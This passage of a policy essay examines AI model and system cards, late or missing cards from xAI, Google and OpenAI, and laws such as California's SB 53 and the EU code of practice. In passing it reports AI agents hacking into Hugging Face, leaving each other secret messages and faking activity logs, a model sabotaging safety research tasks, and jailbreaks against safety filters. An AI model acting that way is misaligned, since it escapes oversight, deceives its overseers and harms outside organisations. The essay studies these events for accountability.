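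Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Users meanwhile discovered some of the model's behaviour themselves, including that it tended to look up Elon Musk's views before answering political questions. xAI confirmed the problem and changed the model's instructions.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date 20 August, 42 days after the launch. It covers potential for abuse, worrying tendencies such as dishonesty, and skills that could serve good or bad purposes. Zach Stein-Perlman criticised it in AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. xAI reported that Grok 4 had strong abilities in biology and chemistry, so the case for releasing it depended on its safeguards. Yet xAI didn't report having experts try to break them.

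xAI stated that Grok 4 answered no more than about 1% of harmful queries, even when the tests included jailbreaks. About a week after the card appeared, Stein-Perlman found that the model would still comply with a plain request for instructions on making a nerve agent. xAI then fixed this. He suspects that the company's test questions were unrealistic, perhaps because they all stated openly that the user wanted to do harm.

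He also noticed that xAI had changed the card. The original included findings from the UK AI Security Institute, which had judged that Grok 4 without safeguards posed "a plausible risk" of helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon. The institute added that other companies' frontier models were similar. xAI removed this passage on 21 or 22 August without announcing it, and left the "last updated" date at 20 August. It kept a claim that outside testing had found the model less skilled at hacking than a human professional, but no longer named the tester.

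The institute's finding makes the 42-day delay more serious than the others. According to Stein-Perlman, Grok 4 had no meaningful safeguards when it launched in July. If he is right, the public was using something close to the unprotected version that worried the institute. If xAI had published a card on 9 July, it would have had to describe the safeguards or admit there were none.

### Grok models since then

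xAI went on to publish cards for Grok 4 Fast in September 2025, Grok 4.1 in November and Grok 4.20 in April 2026. It also used the name SpaceXAI after SpaceX acquired it in February 2026.

Grok 4.5 launched on 8 July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Park's *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (2026) reported that it had no model card and no safety benchmarks. xAI does have a card for the model on its website, but it is unclear when the first version appeared, so Park may have been right on launch day. SpaceXAI has also posted a longer version. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* states that its main purpose is to describe the model's strengths and limitations so that readers know where it is most useful. This is close to what Mitchell and colleagues had in mind in 2018, but it gives safety a smaller role than other frontier developers do.

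Grok 4.6 probably had a card within days of its launch, so the report that it had none is harder to defend. Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) claimed on 13 August that xAI had shipped a second model in a row without a card. But SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* is dated 12 August, the day of the launch, and xAI revised it on 17 August to correct some results. xAI may still have posted the card a little after the model, since a printed date isn't proof, as the quiet change to the Grok 4 card showed.

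xAI introduced Grok 4.7 on 21 September, and Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*, a product page from the coding company that SpaceX bought, links to an official card with capability and safeguard tests. The record for 2026 is therefore better than the trade press suggested, although xAI could have prevented the confusion over Grok 4.5 by putting a publication date and a list of changes in the card.

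### What counts as a release

Google and OpenAI each justified a late card by treating early access as less than a full release. Under the lawmakers' definition, a model is released when it becomes publicly accessible, so Gemini 2.5 Pro was released on 25 March, when anyone could use it for free. Deep Research is less clear because users had to pay for OpenAI's most expensive plan. But OpenAI didn't select or vet those users, so limiting access this way did little to reduce the risk of misuse.

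Google's card also weakens the "experimental" defence. It covers the preview but reports benchmark scores from the experimental model of 25 March. If the two versions were similar enough to share capability scores, Google could have published a card for the experimental one.

Developers can publish a short card at launch and add to it later, even if they want to learn from early use before writing a full one because a launch-day version may soon need correcting. On 3 February, OpenAI told readers in a few sentences that Deep Research was a Medium risk, and it revised its card for GPT-6 Astra on three days in the first month. A developer that waits until a model leaves the experimental stage also sets its own deadline, because it decides when that stage ends.

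### What counts as a new model

A new name doesn't reliably show whether a model needs a new card. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), a filing for the European Union, describes Grok 4.6 as a fine-tuning of Grok 4.5, meaning that the existing model was given further training. Deutscher's *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7 has a new base model, the version that comes out of the first phase of training. xAI published a card for both.

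Bankston feared that Google's plan for one detailed report per model family might leave out versions fine-tuned for work such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original. For example, OpenAI built Deep Research by adapting an early version of o3 for browsing, and the adapted model needed tests for malicious web pages that a chatbot without web access wouldn't need.

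A model can also change while its name stays the same. The biotechnology company LatchBio tested several versions of Grok 4.6 on requests for biological research, some of which were harmful requests in disguise. *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards* reports that the version then in service was the best the company had tested at refusing the harmful requests while helping with the legitimate ones, and a significant improvement on earlier versions. A later change could make the safeguards worse, and a card from launch day would be wrong after a change in either direction.

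How people run a model also matters. Grok 4.20 can work alone or as a team of several agents, but xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) mostly covers the single-agent mode. A better rule than "one card per name" would be to update the card whenever a change to the model, its tools or its safeguards could noticeably alter the reported results.

### What counts as a frontier model

A phrase like "overall more powerful" is hard to apply, as Gemini 2.5 Pro shows. The model topped Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two anonymous answers, with a rating of 1437 against 1406 for an updated GPT-4o, according to *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5*. Under the usual formula for such ratings, 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), a lead of *d* = 31 points means winning about 54% of comparisons. In Google's card, the model came first on seven of the ten benchmarks that include a rival's score, counting only single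 attempts. It lost to Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a major coding test, to o3-mini on another coding test, and to GPT-4.5 on factual questions.

Most people would still call that the frontier, and Google defended itself by citing the stage of the release, not the model's ability. For GPT-4.1, the answer depends on the wording of the commitments. If the White House text refers to the frontier on the day of release, OpenAI's position is reasonable, since stronger models existed. If it refers to the frontier of July 2023, OpenAI was obliged to publish a report on GPT-4.1, assuming the model was better overall than GPT-4. OpenAI also has a fairly good defence under the Seoul wording, because GPT-4.1 trailed the leading reasoning models on many tests.

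Any relative definition is a problem because danger depends on what a model can do, whatever its rank. If the ten best models could all help a novice make a weapon, a rule that covered only the best one would miss nine of them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework avoids this problem because its thresholds describe fixed levels of ability. A reporting rule could do the same, for example by requiring a card for any model with greater capabilities or weaker safeguards than the last one the company assessed in full.

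### How far competition explains the delays

Bankston described Google's card as part of "a race to the bottom" on safety and transparency. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, also told Fortune that companies felt more pressure than before to be first. The launch dates are consistent with her account. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same week that OpenAI released a popular image generator, and OpenAI launched GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini within three days in April. Transformer cites a Wired report that several of Google's product reviewers had quit because they felt the company hadn't fully addressed their concerns about launches.

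OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in the week it released GPT-4.1, and the change shows directly that it takes its rivals into account. According to Kahn and Nolan, the company would now consider releasing a model with a critical level of risk if a competitor had already released a similar one. However, this change concerns decisions about releasing models, not publishing cards.

Some cards were late or missing because of company choices about which models to document, rather than a shortage of time. OpenAI produced a card for o3 and o4-mini in the same week that it declined to write one for GPT-4.1, so it had the staff and procedures but chose which models deserved a card. *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) notes that Google's general practice was to publish technical reports only for models it considered past the experimental stage. A shortage of time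 and staff is a more plausible explanation for xAI, which had only a few safety employees, according to Stein-Perlman.

Competition may still have influenced those policies. A company that calls a launch experimental gets users and publicity weeks before it has to show its safety results, which gives it an advantage over rivals that wait for their cards. None of the companies gave this as its reason, and the public evidence includes no internal discussion of the delays. Politics may have contributed too. Nolan and Kahn point out that the Trump administration was taking a lighter approach to AI regulation than the administration that had negotiated the White House commitments.

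The later Grok releases suggest that competition doesn't make late cards inevitable. Competition was at least as intense in August 2026, when xAI dated its Grok 4.6 card to the day of the launch. By then California's SB 53 required developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, and that requirement may have mattered more than any promise companies made in Seoul.

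## Cards as legal documents

Publishing a card, previously voluntary, became a legal duty in California on 1 January 2026, when Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier, stricter bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required annual audits. SB 53 relies mainly on publication instead.

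### Who has to report, and when

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Fine-tuning and other later training count towards the total (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), so a model that took 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train originally and 3 × 10²⁵ afterwards would qualify. The law gives extra duties to "large" frontier developers, which are companies that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

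Because the limit is fixed, a company can't avoid reporting by pointing to a stronger model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. But developers often keep secret how much computing power they use, so outsiders may not know whether the law covers a particular model. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, and consider whether outsiders could verify who falls under them.

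A developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with, deploying" any new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an older one. Deploying means making the model available to third parties, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Google would now find it harder to release a model to everyone and publish the card three weeks later, although a company might still argue that its early users were mainly there to evaluate the model. Large developers also have some control over what counts as substantial, because they explain in their own safety frameworks how they decide when a modified model needs a new report.

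### What the report must contain

Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Most of this would have fitted under the first two headings of the 2018 model card. A large developer must add four summaries about catastrophic risk, which is the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons, certain serious crimes or cyberattacks committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

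Developers can comply by publishing the information "as part of a larger document, including a system card or model card".

Another team can use a safety finding by interpreting the result, repeating the test or adopting the method. The four summaries help mostly with interpretation:

| Required summary | Interpret the result | Repeat the test | Adopt the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessments of catastrophic risk | Partly, if the developer names the tests | No; prompts, tools and number of attempts are optional | No |
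| Results of those assessments | Partly; human baselines and margins of error are optional | No | No |
| How far outside evaluators were involved | Helps readers judge how independent the evidence is | No | No |
| Other steps taken under the safety framework | Helps readers see which protections the developer used | No | In outline at most |

A large developer could arguably provide all four summaries in one short paragraph, such as this invented one:

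> We assessed the model for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks under our safety framework. It stayed below our thresholds in all three areas. Two outside organisations took part in the cyber tests. We applied the safeguards our framework requires.

This paragraph names no test and gives no score, so it would meet almost none of STREAM's criteria for a biology test. SB 53 doesn't define "summary", and a court might require more. But the law's lack of detail is partly deliberate. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft pointed out that the bill set no particular standards for plans and only required developers to explain whether and how they managed catastrophic risks. The final law encourages developers to match the industry's best practice in their reports but doesn't require it.

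Developers may also redact a report where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must then describe "the character and justification of the redaction", as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Readers therefore at least learn that something is missing. However, leaving a test's prompts out of a summary probably doesn't count as redaction, so the developer wouldn't have to explain the omission.

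### What California receives in confidence

Some of the information that developers must provide goes only to the state.

| Information | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | The public | By the time of release |
| Safety framework of a large developer | The public | Within 30 days of a material change, with a justification |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk from a large developer's internal use of its models | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
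| Critical safety incidents | The same office | Within 15 days of discovery |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report on incidents, containing only anonymised and combined information.

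The internal-use summaries fill a gap left by cards. Anthropic does not have to publish a transparency report on its unreleased "Model 2" because it has not deployed the model. It must still send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using the model internally, but other developers will learn nothing from that summary.

The incident rules failed to cover the best-known incident of 2026. A critical safety incident must involve one of the following:

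- death or injury after someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it.

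Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. At a hearing in August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The rule on deception comes closest to requiring a report. METR found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, and OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills rather than trying to provoke deception. Even so, the rule would apply only if their behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which is debatable.

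OpenAI disclosed the hack anyway and then asked California to strengthen the law. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wants developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI's proposed definition of such incidents does not require a death. It covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, which would include the Hugging Face case.

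### The EU Model Report

The European Union requires more detail than California but makes less of it public. Makers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice or by other means. Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" must give the AI Office, part of the European Commission, a Safety and Security Model Report before release and keep it up to date. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists the report's contents: how the developer identified and analysed the risks, what it did to reduce them, how the model behaves, what outside evaluators found, and any material changes in the risks.

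Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, signatories publish a high-level summary when it is needed to reduce risks, unless the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" relative to an existing one. A European official could therefore have a detailed account of a safeguard that other developers know only in outline or not at all. The Code mentions the benefits of sharing evaluation methods, but in an introductory statement of principle rather than as a commitment. It also preserves commercial confidentiality.

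Signatories must also report serious incidents to regulators, within two days if they affect critical infrastructure. The EU's definition of harm is broader than California's and includes disruption to infrastructure and violations of people's rights, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Act gave the Commission no power to enforce them until 2 August 2026. From that date it could demand information, obtain access to a model or order a recall. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

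### New York and Illinois

New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, subject to an amendment the governor had negotiated, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. The amended law closely resembles SB 53. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* identifies a few remaining differences. For example, RAISE exempts university research and applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in New York. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident in New York, compared with 15 days in most cases in California.

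On 6 July 2026, Illinois enacted a law that will require large developers to pay an independent auditor to check their compliance every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California and New York only require them to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the duties on safety frameworks and audits don't begin until 2028.

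In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*, it is unclear whether these three laws will be among its targets.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, on 5 February 2026. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that rating calls for several protections, including safeguards against misalignment during large-scale internal use, which are meant to catch a model that deceives staff or sabotages their work.

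The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) explains that this became a legal question because SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, even though the developer chooses what the framework contains. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

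OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) already contained the company's defence. In a note, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" its framework was ambiguous, because readers might think that any internal use of a model with High cyber capability required the safeguards. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when such capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. A spokesperson told Fortune that, based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. The spokesperson also said the company was confident it had complied with the law.

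OpenAI's reading makes some sense, because a model that can't work alone for long is less likely to carry out a complicated plan against its developer. But Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, didn't think the framework was ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the framework before releasing the model.

The card also gave OpenAI's critics much of their evidence. In it, OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests or threshold for long-range autonomy. OpenAI also said the model had completed long cyber exercises, and took this as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". A US government tester had seen the model make progress over tens of hours. OpenAI monitored internal use only after the fact, which it said would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards.

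OpenAI could not be certain that the model had High cyber capability, so it assumed that it did. It also could not reliably measure long-range autonomy, but in that case it relied on the lack of evidence that the model had it. A cautious developer would have assumed the model had both abilities, especially since the safeguards were meant to protect against a model that might hide what it could do.

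The wording of the note also matters under SB 53. If OpenAI was making a material change to its framework, it had 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. It had no duty to publish a revision if it was only explaining what the framework had always meant. The law excuses false or misleading statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, but it has no such exception for a developer that fails to follow its framework. An honest misreading might therefore excuse OpenAI's statements about its compliance, but not the missing safeguards.

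No public ruling has settled this. The Attorney General's office told Fortune in February that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. After the Hugging Face hack in July, the Midas Project renewed its argument. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quotes the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, as saying that the models involved clearly had long-range autonomy and asking where the safeguards were. Even if those models had long-range autonomy, that doesn't prove GPT-5.3-Codex had it five months earlier. The Attorney General has since opened an investigation into the hack, and OpenAI is rewriting its framework.

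### Whether the law raises the minimum

The clearest improvement under SB 53 is the deadline, which neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments had. After the law took effect, xAI dated its Grok 4.6 card to the day of the launch, although the timing of its Grok 4.5 card is unclear. Companies such as OpenAI already published cards with most major releases, so the law should make the biggest difference to developers that published late or not at all.

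Disclosure rules can also adapt to a fast-moving technology more easily than detailed technical rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for this reason, and supports holding developers to their own safety commitments.

The law has less effect on a card's contents. Johnston described the law's minimum requirements as very low, since a company can adopt almost any safety plan but must then follow it and describe it honestly. Companies could even benefit from making vague promises, because precise commitments are easier to break. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was possible only because OpenAI had named a specific safeguard.

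Enforcement is another weakness. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said in August 2026 that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. The penalties are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million, and less for larger companies. Frontier developers below that revenue must also publish reports, but the law's penalty clause doesn't apply to them.

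*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, offers a more hopeful view. It presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better laws later, with companies designing their own safety practices and disclosing the evidence behind them while government bodies check their claims. The report recommends that California build its evaluation capacity and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It also treats the level of detail in safety frameworks as something the state still has to decide. California could therefore get more from SB 53 than it does now, but so far it relies more on trusting companies than on verifying their claims.

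### Whether liability makes cards more guarded

SB 53 prohibits developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers must also not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The law requires only a summary, and a company's lawyers may see each additional sentence as another statement someone could challenge. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex could strengthen that view, because OpenAI's critics relied on admissions that a shorter card would have left out.

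Anthropic surveyed 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6, and METR found that Anthropic's summary of their answers was inaccurate. A company worried about liability could check such a summary more carefully, which would help readers, or just leave out the survey.

The rule covers only material errors and protects reasonable statements made in good faith, which should reduce the temptation to cut content from a card. Leaving out an important result can also be misleading, so a shorter card isn't automatically legally safer.

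Cards from before and after January 2026 don't show a general retreat. In November 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* covered a model that the company considered very capable in cybersecurity but below High. The February card for GPT-5.3-Codex contains plenty of unflattering results about safeguards:

- Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, single techniques that work on many harmful requests. They found six that worked fully against OpenAI's cyber filter.
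- In a separate exercise, testers confirmed 132 cases in which the filter should have blocked something and didn't.
- The UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours.
- On a deliberately difficult set of the model's answers, the filter caught 88.8% of those it should have caught, but only 24.1% of the answers it flagged belonged in that group.

The comparison can't isolate the law's effect, because a model rated High needs stronger safeguards and OpenAI had to explain why they were sufficient. OpenAI also describes this part of the card as a public summary of an internal report that contains details unsuitable for publication, such as information that might help attackers. Readers can't tell whether the lawyers removed anything else. Cards from Anthropic suggest the same conclusion as OpenAI's, since Anthropic's September 2026 card described the faulty training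 tasks that had taught its models to guess passwords.

The evidence on safety frameworks is more systematic. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks and compared commitments across 12 revisions. A change counted as silent if the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or announcement, did not identify it. Developers had published accounts of eight revisions. Of the 392 material changes in those eight, 30% were silent. The figure rises to 64% if it includes changes the developer mentioned only vaguely, for example by naming a group of commitments without saying what had happened to them.

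By the stricter count, 70% of changes that weakened or removed a commitment were silent, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. Google DeepMind, for example, dropped the figure "2x" from a threshold for faster AI research while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Zhu does not infer that companies hide such changes on purpose, because the people who write changelogs may be more interested in what they added.

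The silent share was 60% in the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five completed afterwards. If the changes were independent, this gap of about seven points would have a margin of error of roughly ten points either way. The real uncertainty is larger because many of the changes come from the same revision. The figures give no sign that the law made developers more open, but the gap is too uncertain to show that it made them more guarded.

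The study is also limited because language models did much of the coding, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. It excludes cards, so it is only indirect evidence about them.

Zhu traces part of the problem to the wording of the law. California requires developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, but they can do so in general terms, without listing the commitments they altered. The EU requires a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, though a broad description can satisfy that too. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A similar rule for cards could require developers to list the tests they have dropped and the thresholds they moved since the previous release.

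## Whether outsiders can check and reuse what cards contain

In 2026 Simula, a Norwegian research institute, reviewed Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to find out how much of it an outsider could verify. The reviewers, from Simula's Centre for AI Security and Safety, compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models. According to their review, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outsiders can't reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results.

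Some of those results depend on internal test software or proprietary methods, which Anthropic could publish. Others took so much computing power that few teams could repeat them. Anthropic also ran some tests in configurations that its public API doesn't offer, so outsiders couldn't repeat those tests even with a perfect description. For a time, outsiders couldn't rerun anything, because Anthropic had shut down both models for all users in response to a US export-control order.

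The UK AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula's most serious charge is that Anthropic reported this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. In its launch announcement, Anthropic described the model's overall level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. Both findings can be correct, because an average over many behaviours can stay level while one of them gets much worse. But the card is 317 pages long, and many readers will stop at the average and miss the change.

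Simula judged that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about test contamination and about how its models compare with competitors' models. But Simula also noticed that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contamination. Simula found comparable safety regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and concluded that most of the problems are common to the industry.

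### Repeating a published score

To repeat a benchmark result, another team needs to know the settings. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project that gathers published results in one place, lists 213 results for OpenAI's GPT-5 on 118 benchmarks, from 19 organisations. For 202 of those results (95%), the tester left out at least one of two basic settings: the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the maximum output length.

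This is a crude measure. A team can sometimes repeat a test well enough without the temperature, and both settings are of little use without the prompts. Many of the results also come from outside testers, so OpenAI isn't responsible for all the gaps. Still, results can differ widely between testers. Three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%.

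The team also needs the same version of the model. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI calls the systems it tested gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while its API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the card doesn't link the safety scores to a snapshot. An outsider who gets a different score therefore can't tell whether OpenAI made a mistake or changed the model. OpenAI did date the versions that SecureBio used in its biology tests (13 and 26 July), but neither date matches the August snapshot.

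Safeguards can also obstruct outside tests. When Fable 5's filters flagged a prompt sent through the API, the tester got a refusal and could either count the task as failed or fall back to Opus 4.8 for an answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that some evaluators tried to measure Fable 5 alone, while others measured the product as customers would use it, including refusals and fallbacks. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, recorded a fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its main index. Independent evaluators could not run these comparisons on Mythos 5 because it was not publicly available.

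Refusals can change which model looks better. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that GPT-5 had higher raw scores than Fable 5 on two older text benchmarks, but Fable 5 was more accurate on the questions it answered. Suppose a model refuses 20% of questions and gets 90% of the rest right. Its raw score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, below a rival that answers everything and scores 80%. If it had answered every question, it could have scored anywhere from 72% to 92%. The 90% figure fairly estimates its ability only if the refused questions were no harder than the others. They may well have been harder if the filter reacts to advanced biology.

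Cards can help here because a developer can switch off its own model's safeguards and report results that outsiders may not be able to get. In July 2026, SpaceXAI compared Grok 4.5 with its rivals on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known security flaws. It gave Claude Opus 4.8 0% because the model had refused every task. In the Grok 4.6 card a month later, SpaceXAI took its rivals' scores from their own cards where it could, using results without safeguards. Opus 4.8 rose from 0% to 78.1%, and GPT-5.5 rose from 73.7% to 81.8%, which moved it ahead of Grok 4.5. The new comparison is much more informative, but SpaceXAI had to trust scores that its competitors had reported.

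A developer's description of a test can also be wrong at first. Anthropic published the Fable 5 card on 9 June and corrected its account of BenchCAD, a design test, on 25 June. The original account included a grading change that Anthropic had not yet made when it ran the test, so a team that followed it would have graded answers differently from Anthropic. The day after publishing the Claude Mythos Preview card, Anthropic changed a name so that readers would not confuse its private version of a capabilities index with the public leaderboard.

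Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI similarly clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model. Readers need this information because a model that does well on tests resembling its training may do badly on others.

### A proposed standard for safety claims

A scientific conference can refuse a paper that leaves out such details. In May 2026, four researchers at Oxford proposed that NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, set a reproducibility standard for papers about the safety of frontier models. Their paper, *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), describes an "evidential inversion", in which the claims with the greatest consequences are often the hardest to reproduce. Researchers who report a score on a standard image-recognition test usually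 release their code and data, whereas a company that calls its model safe enough to release may publish only a summary.

The standard would apply to papers that use their results to argue that a model should be released, is below a danger threshold, or has adequate protection. It would not apply to a paper that only reports a benchmark score without drawing such a conclusion. To prevent companies from avoiding the rule with small but dangerous models, it would also cover any paper that tests for skills such as autonomous hacking or help with weapons, however little computing power went into the model.

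Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish five types of claim:

| Claim | Example | What others need to evaluate it | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts | Prompts, grading method, scoring guide, model version | Prompts, instructions for graders, reason for the threshold |
| Better alignment | Training cut toxic answers by 80% | Training settings, the reward model that scored answers in training, test procedure, original model | Reward model and procedure |
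| Red-team summary | Outside testers found no help with weapons above the threshold | Test protocol, threshold and the reason for it, scope of the test | Protocol and reason for the threshold |
| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of jailbreak variants | Jailbreaks, the principles used in training, scoring guide, model version | Jailbreaks and scoring guide |
| Risk summary | The model poses a low risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, method, testers' qualifications, scoring criteria | A clear method and independent access |

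Researchers would normally have to publish this material. If publication would be dangerous, they could show it in confidence to a panel of academics and staff from government AI safety institutes. The panel would then publish a statement on whether the evidence was adequate. If a confidential review was also impossible, researchers could still mention the result but not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or ready for release.

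Each claim would also need a scope statement. In an invented example, a company tests its model with 2,400 prompts and claims that the model falls below a threshold for help with weapons. In the scope statement, the company discloses that the testers weakened the model's refusals and switched off its other safeguards, but gave it no tools for working as an agent. It also discloses that nobody estimated the grader's error rate or controlled for the model recognising the test. The claim could still be true, but readers would know where it might fail.

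Vishwarupe and colleagues answer five objections, including the worry that some evidence is too sensitive to publish. They reply that medical ethics boards and software-security teams already review sensitive material in private. To limit leaks and conflicts of interest on the panel, they propose fixed terms, logs of who read what, and a rule that members step aside if they have worked with the company in the past five years. Another objection is that a test can't be reproducible when models behave differently in real use. The scope statement is meant to address this by making the uncertainty visible.

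The other two objections are that strict rules might drive companies away from NeurIPS and that companies can influence governments without its approval. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies submit their most important technical work there because peer review gives it a legitimacy that a corporate report lacks. They also say that a company unable to show its evidence even in private has revealed something about its claim.

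This reply is weakest for claims that a new model is safe, which matter most here. A company can publish such a claim in a card on the day of release without a conference's approval, and stricter rules for papers would give it less reason to write one. The confidential panel would also take at most five papers a year at first. The proposal could still improve cards indirectly, because the table works equally well as a checklist for them and the scope statement would require perhaps a paragraph per claim from a developer.

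Reproducibility also doesn't make a test valid. If another team had repeated OpenAI's single-answer version of the Virology Capabilities Test, it would probably have found the same misleading tie between o1 and o3.

### Methods that have spread between developers

One way to check whether cards spread safety methods is to look for one developer's tests in another's cards. The table tracks several such tests.

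| Test | Where it came from | Where it appears later | What made reuse possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | Questions from FutureHouse, new format from OpenAI | SpaceXAI's cards | Published questions, and possibly OpenAI's cards |
| Virology Capabilities Test | SecureBio and its partners | Cards from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI | A paper, and test-makers who work with developers |
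| CyberGym | A research paper from 2025 | SpaceXAI's cards, with scores from rivals' cards | A public benchmark |
| MASK, a test of honesty | A research paper from 2025 | SpaceXAI's cards, with different grading | A public dataset |
| HealthBench | OpenAI | Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 | Data and code that OpenAI released |
| TroubleshootingBench | OpenAI | Not in SpaceXAI's cards | Only a description is public |
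| Petri, for automated behaviour audits | Anthropic | Not in SpaceXAI's cards | Code that Anthropic released |

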